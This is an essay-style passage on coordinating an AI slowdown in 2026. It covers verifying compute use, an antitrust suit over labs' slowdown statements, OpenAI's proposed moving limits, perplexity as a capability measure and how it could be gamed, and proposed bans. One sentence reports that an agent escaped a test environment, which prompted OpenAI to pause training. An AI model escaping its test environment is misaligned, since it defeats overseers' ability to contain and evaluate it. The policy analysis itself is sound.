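People disagree about how easily a country or company could cheat. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be extremely hard to hide because it would need huge data centres that other countries could observe, for example by satellite. Anthropic considers training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos. Both can be right, because outsiders can easily spot a data centre and still struggle to tell what its chips are doing.

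Outsiders can already find the largest data centres and estimate their capacity, as Epoch AI did for Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, but they can't reliably tell whether the chips are serving customers, training a new model or running automated researchers. An agreement that covered only giant training runs would also miss much of what matters for self-improvement, because a lab could keep making its software more efficient through smaller experiments.

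Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control treaties are rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that weaken a country's security. Treaties work best when inspectors can easily tell the banned technology from civilian technology and when it isn't integrated into the rest of the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both if a country kept it separate from the computers its military uses.

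That separation looks harder in 2026 than when Katzke and Futerman wrote. The labs sell the same kinds of agents they use for research and often run them on the same kinds of chips. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many small sites or needed much less compute. If efficiency triples every year, in two years a project could fit into a data centre a ninth of the size it needs today.

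Access to the labs would make a slowdown easier to verify. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent inspectors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants, and preparing ways to pause particular research workloads at a data centre. Inspectors could check records of how a lab divides its compute, interview staff and test its unreleased models. Proving that no undisclosed model exists would be much harder. METR's visit to Anthropic showed that outsiders can assess a lab's pace when the lab cooperates, but a lab that wanted to cheat would not cooperate in the same way.

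Inspectors have little current law to build on. Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover how labs use AI in their own research or don't specify which measurements to report. Anthropic notes that earlier arms-control systems, such as the one for the intermediate-range missile treaty, took decades to build, and thinks AI developers don't have that long.

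### The September call and the antitrust suit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, days after an employee had quit Anthropic over safety concerns, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted labs to improve their models more slowly, rather than stop, so that work on the risks could keep up. He expected progress would "still seem fast". One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer.

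Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of other large AI companies soon joined the call. Such statements have some value in a trust dilemma, because each lab learns that the others say they see the same danger. They have little value in a prisoner's dilemma, where even a lab that plans to keep racing would like everyone else to slow down.

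To make the statements credible, the labs would have to promise each other something specific. In the United States, agreements between competitors to limit what they offer can violate antitrust law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

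The suit rests on public statements, and companies can call for the same thing without having agreed to do it. A slowdown would work if each lab promised to slow down as long as the others did, but that promise would look much more like the agreement the plaintiffs describe. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

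An agreement to release better models less often could hurt customers, because labs might face less pressure to cut prices. Labs could also use talks about safety to discuss other business. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify which information labs may share, such as incident reports or test methods. A limit on capabilities would be easier to defend legally if a government imposed it, though Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

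### OpenAI's proposal for limits that move

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still describe competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power, so they want it to continue within shared rules.

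According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible place to start, because a lab that can't follow its model's actions has little basis for judging any other safeguard. But Altman and Brockman did not propose a number, an inspector or a penalty. Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*.

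He is right that the proposal currently limits nothing. If the labs filled in the missing parts, it could let each of them slow down without falling behind others that followed the same rules. OpenAI argues that cautious labs need this protection. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a test environment. The pause is evidence that a lab will sometimes stop alone after a serious incident, but not that it would do so for long or before anything had gone wrong.

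### Perplexity as a speed limit

To agree on a shared limit, labs need a common way to measure their models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that they compare models by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training, and a lower score means better predictions. Labs usually report its logarithm, which is the average of the pretraining penalty, −ln(probability of the right token). At a log-perplexity of 0.69, the perplexity is about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. The table uses figures from Pachocki's post, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and converts them assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

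| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, still to come |

The differences look small, but the model already predicts the easy tokens almost perfectly, so it has to get better at predicting the hardest ones. Pachocki thinks prediction is the source of a model's intelligence and that most other training methods only harness it.

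A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over one based on the number of chips. A lab that finds a more efficient training method can build a much better model with the same compute, and a limit on compute would not account for the improvement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute for this reason. Mowshowitz himself considers it a good candidate for one of several measures.

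KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measured these scores on its internal source code. Other labs don't have that code, so comparing labs would require a common set of texts that none of them had trained on. The comparison would also have to correct for how each model splits text into tokens, because longer tokens are harder to predict.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but judged that shared safety measures were worth it. Under the 2013 model, the scores could make the race more dangerous by revealing how close the labs are. They would make it safer only if they led to an agreement.

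### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

The first objection is well supported. Overfeed.news reports, from Pachocki's own post, that writing out a chain of reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity, yet the ARC-AGI results show that it greatly improves what the model can do. Memory and tools can also help without changing the underlying predictor. Pachocki can reply, probably correctly, that all of these work better with a stronger predictor. But two models with the same perplexity could still differ enormously in how dangerous they are.

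Labs normally want a better score on a benchmark, but under a limit they would have a reason to game the test for a worse one. If the test used source code, a lab could leave some code out of pretraining to keep the model's error above the permitted minimum, then teach the missing skills later. Inspectors could make this harder by using secret test texts, but they would still have to know that they were testing the lab's best model.

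The objection about reinforcement learning follows from the other two. A lab that had reached the limit on prediction could keep improving its model through practice on tasks with checkable answers, which the limit didn't cover, and its rivals would have to do the same. The labs could reduce the problem by combining perplexity with time horizons and tests of unreleased agents, but they would have to negotiate each extra measure and could disagree about who had exceeded the limit.

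### What bans and declarations would change

A law can make racing less profitable, which a promise between labs can't. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone has a payoff of 12 and stopping together has a payoff of 10. Suppose a violator has a 25 percent chance of being caught and penalized 12 units. The expected loss of 3 lowers the payoff for racing alone to 9 and the payoff for racing together to −2, so stopping is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the chance of detection were only 5 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 40 units to remove the temptation to race alone.

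In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026).

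Either ban would reassure each American lab that its domestic rivals faced the same rule, and the labs would not need an agreement among themselves that might violate antitrust law. Neither ban would bind Chinese labs, so a government that feared losing to China would still have the same reason to race. A US ban might still help start negotiations by showing that the country was willing to make a sacrifice.

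The effect of the narrower ban would depend on how the law defined self-improvement. If it covered only research without human involvement, a lab could avoid it by having someone approve each step, however little that person understood. If it covered any AI that helps build better AI, it would ban the way every leading lab now works. A rule based on the share of research that AI leads would fall between the two, but Anthropic admits that its estimate of that share is partly subjective.

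The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, would change the incentives much less. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. A signatory that kept racing would therefore lose little. The shared alerts could matter more over time, because a lab or government that learned of several near-disasters elsewhere might decide the danger was greater than it had thought and become more willing to stop if others did.
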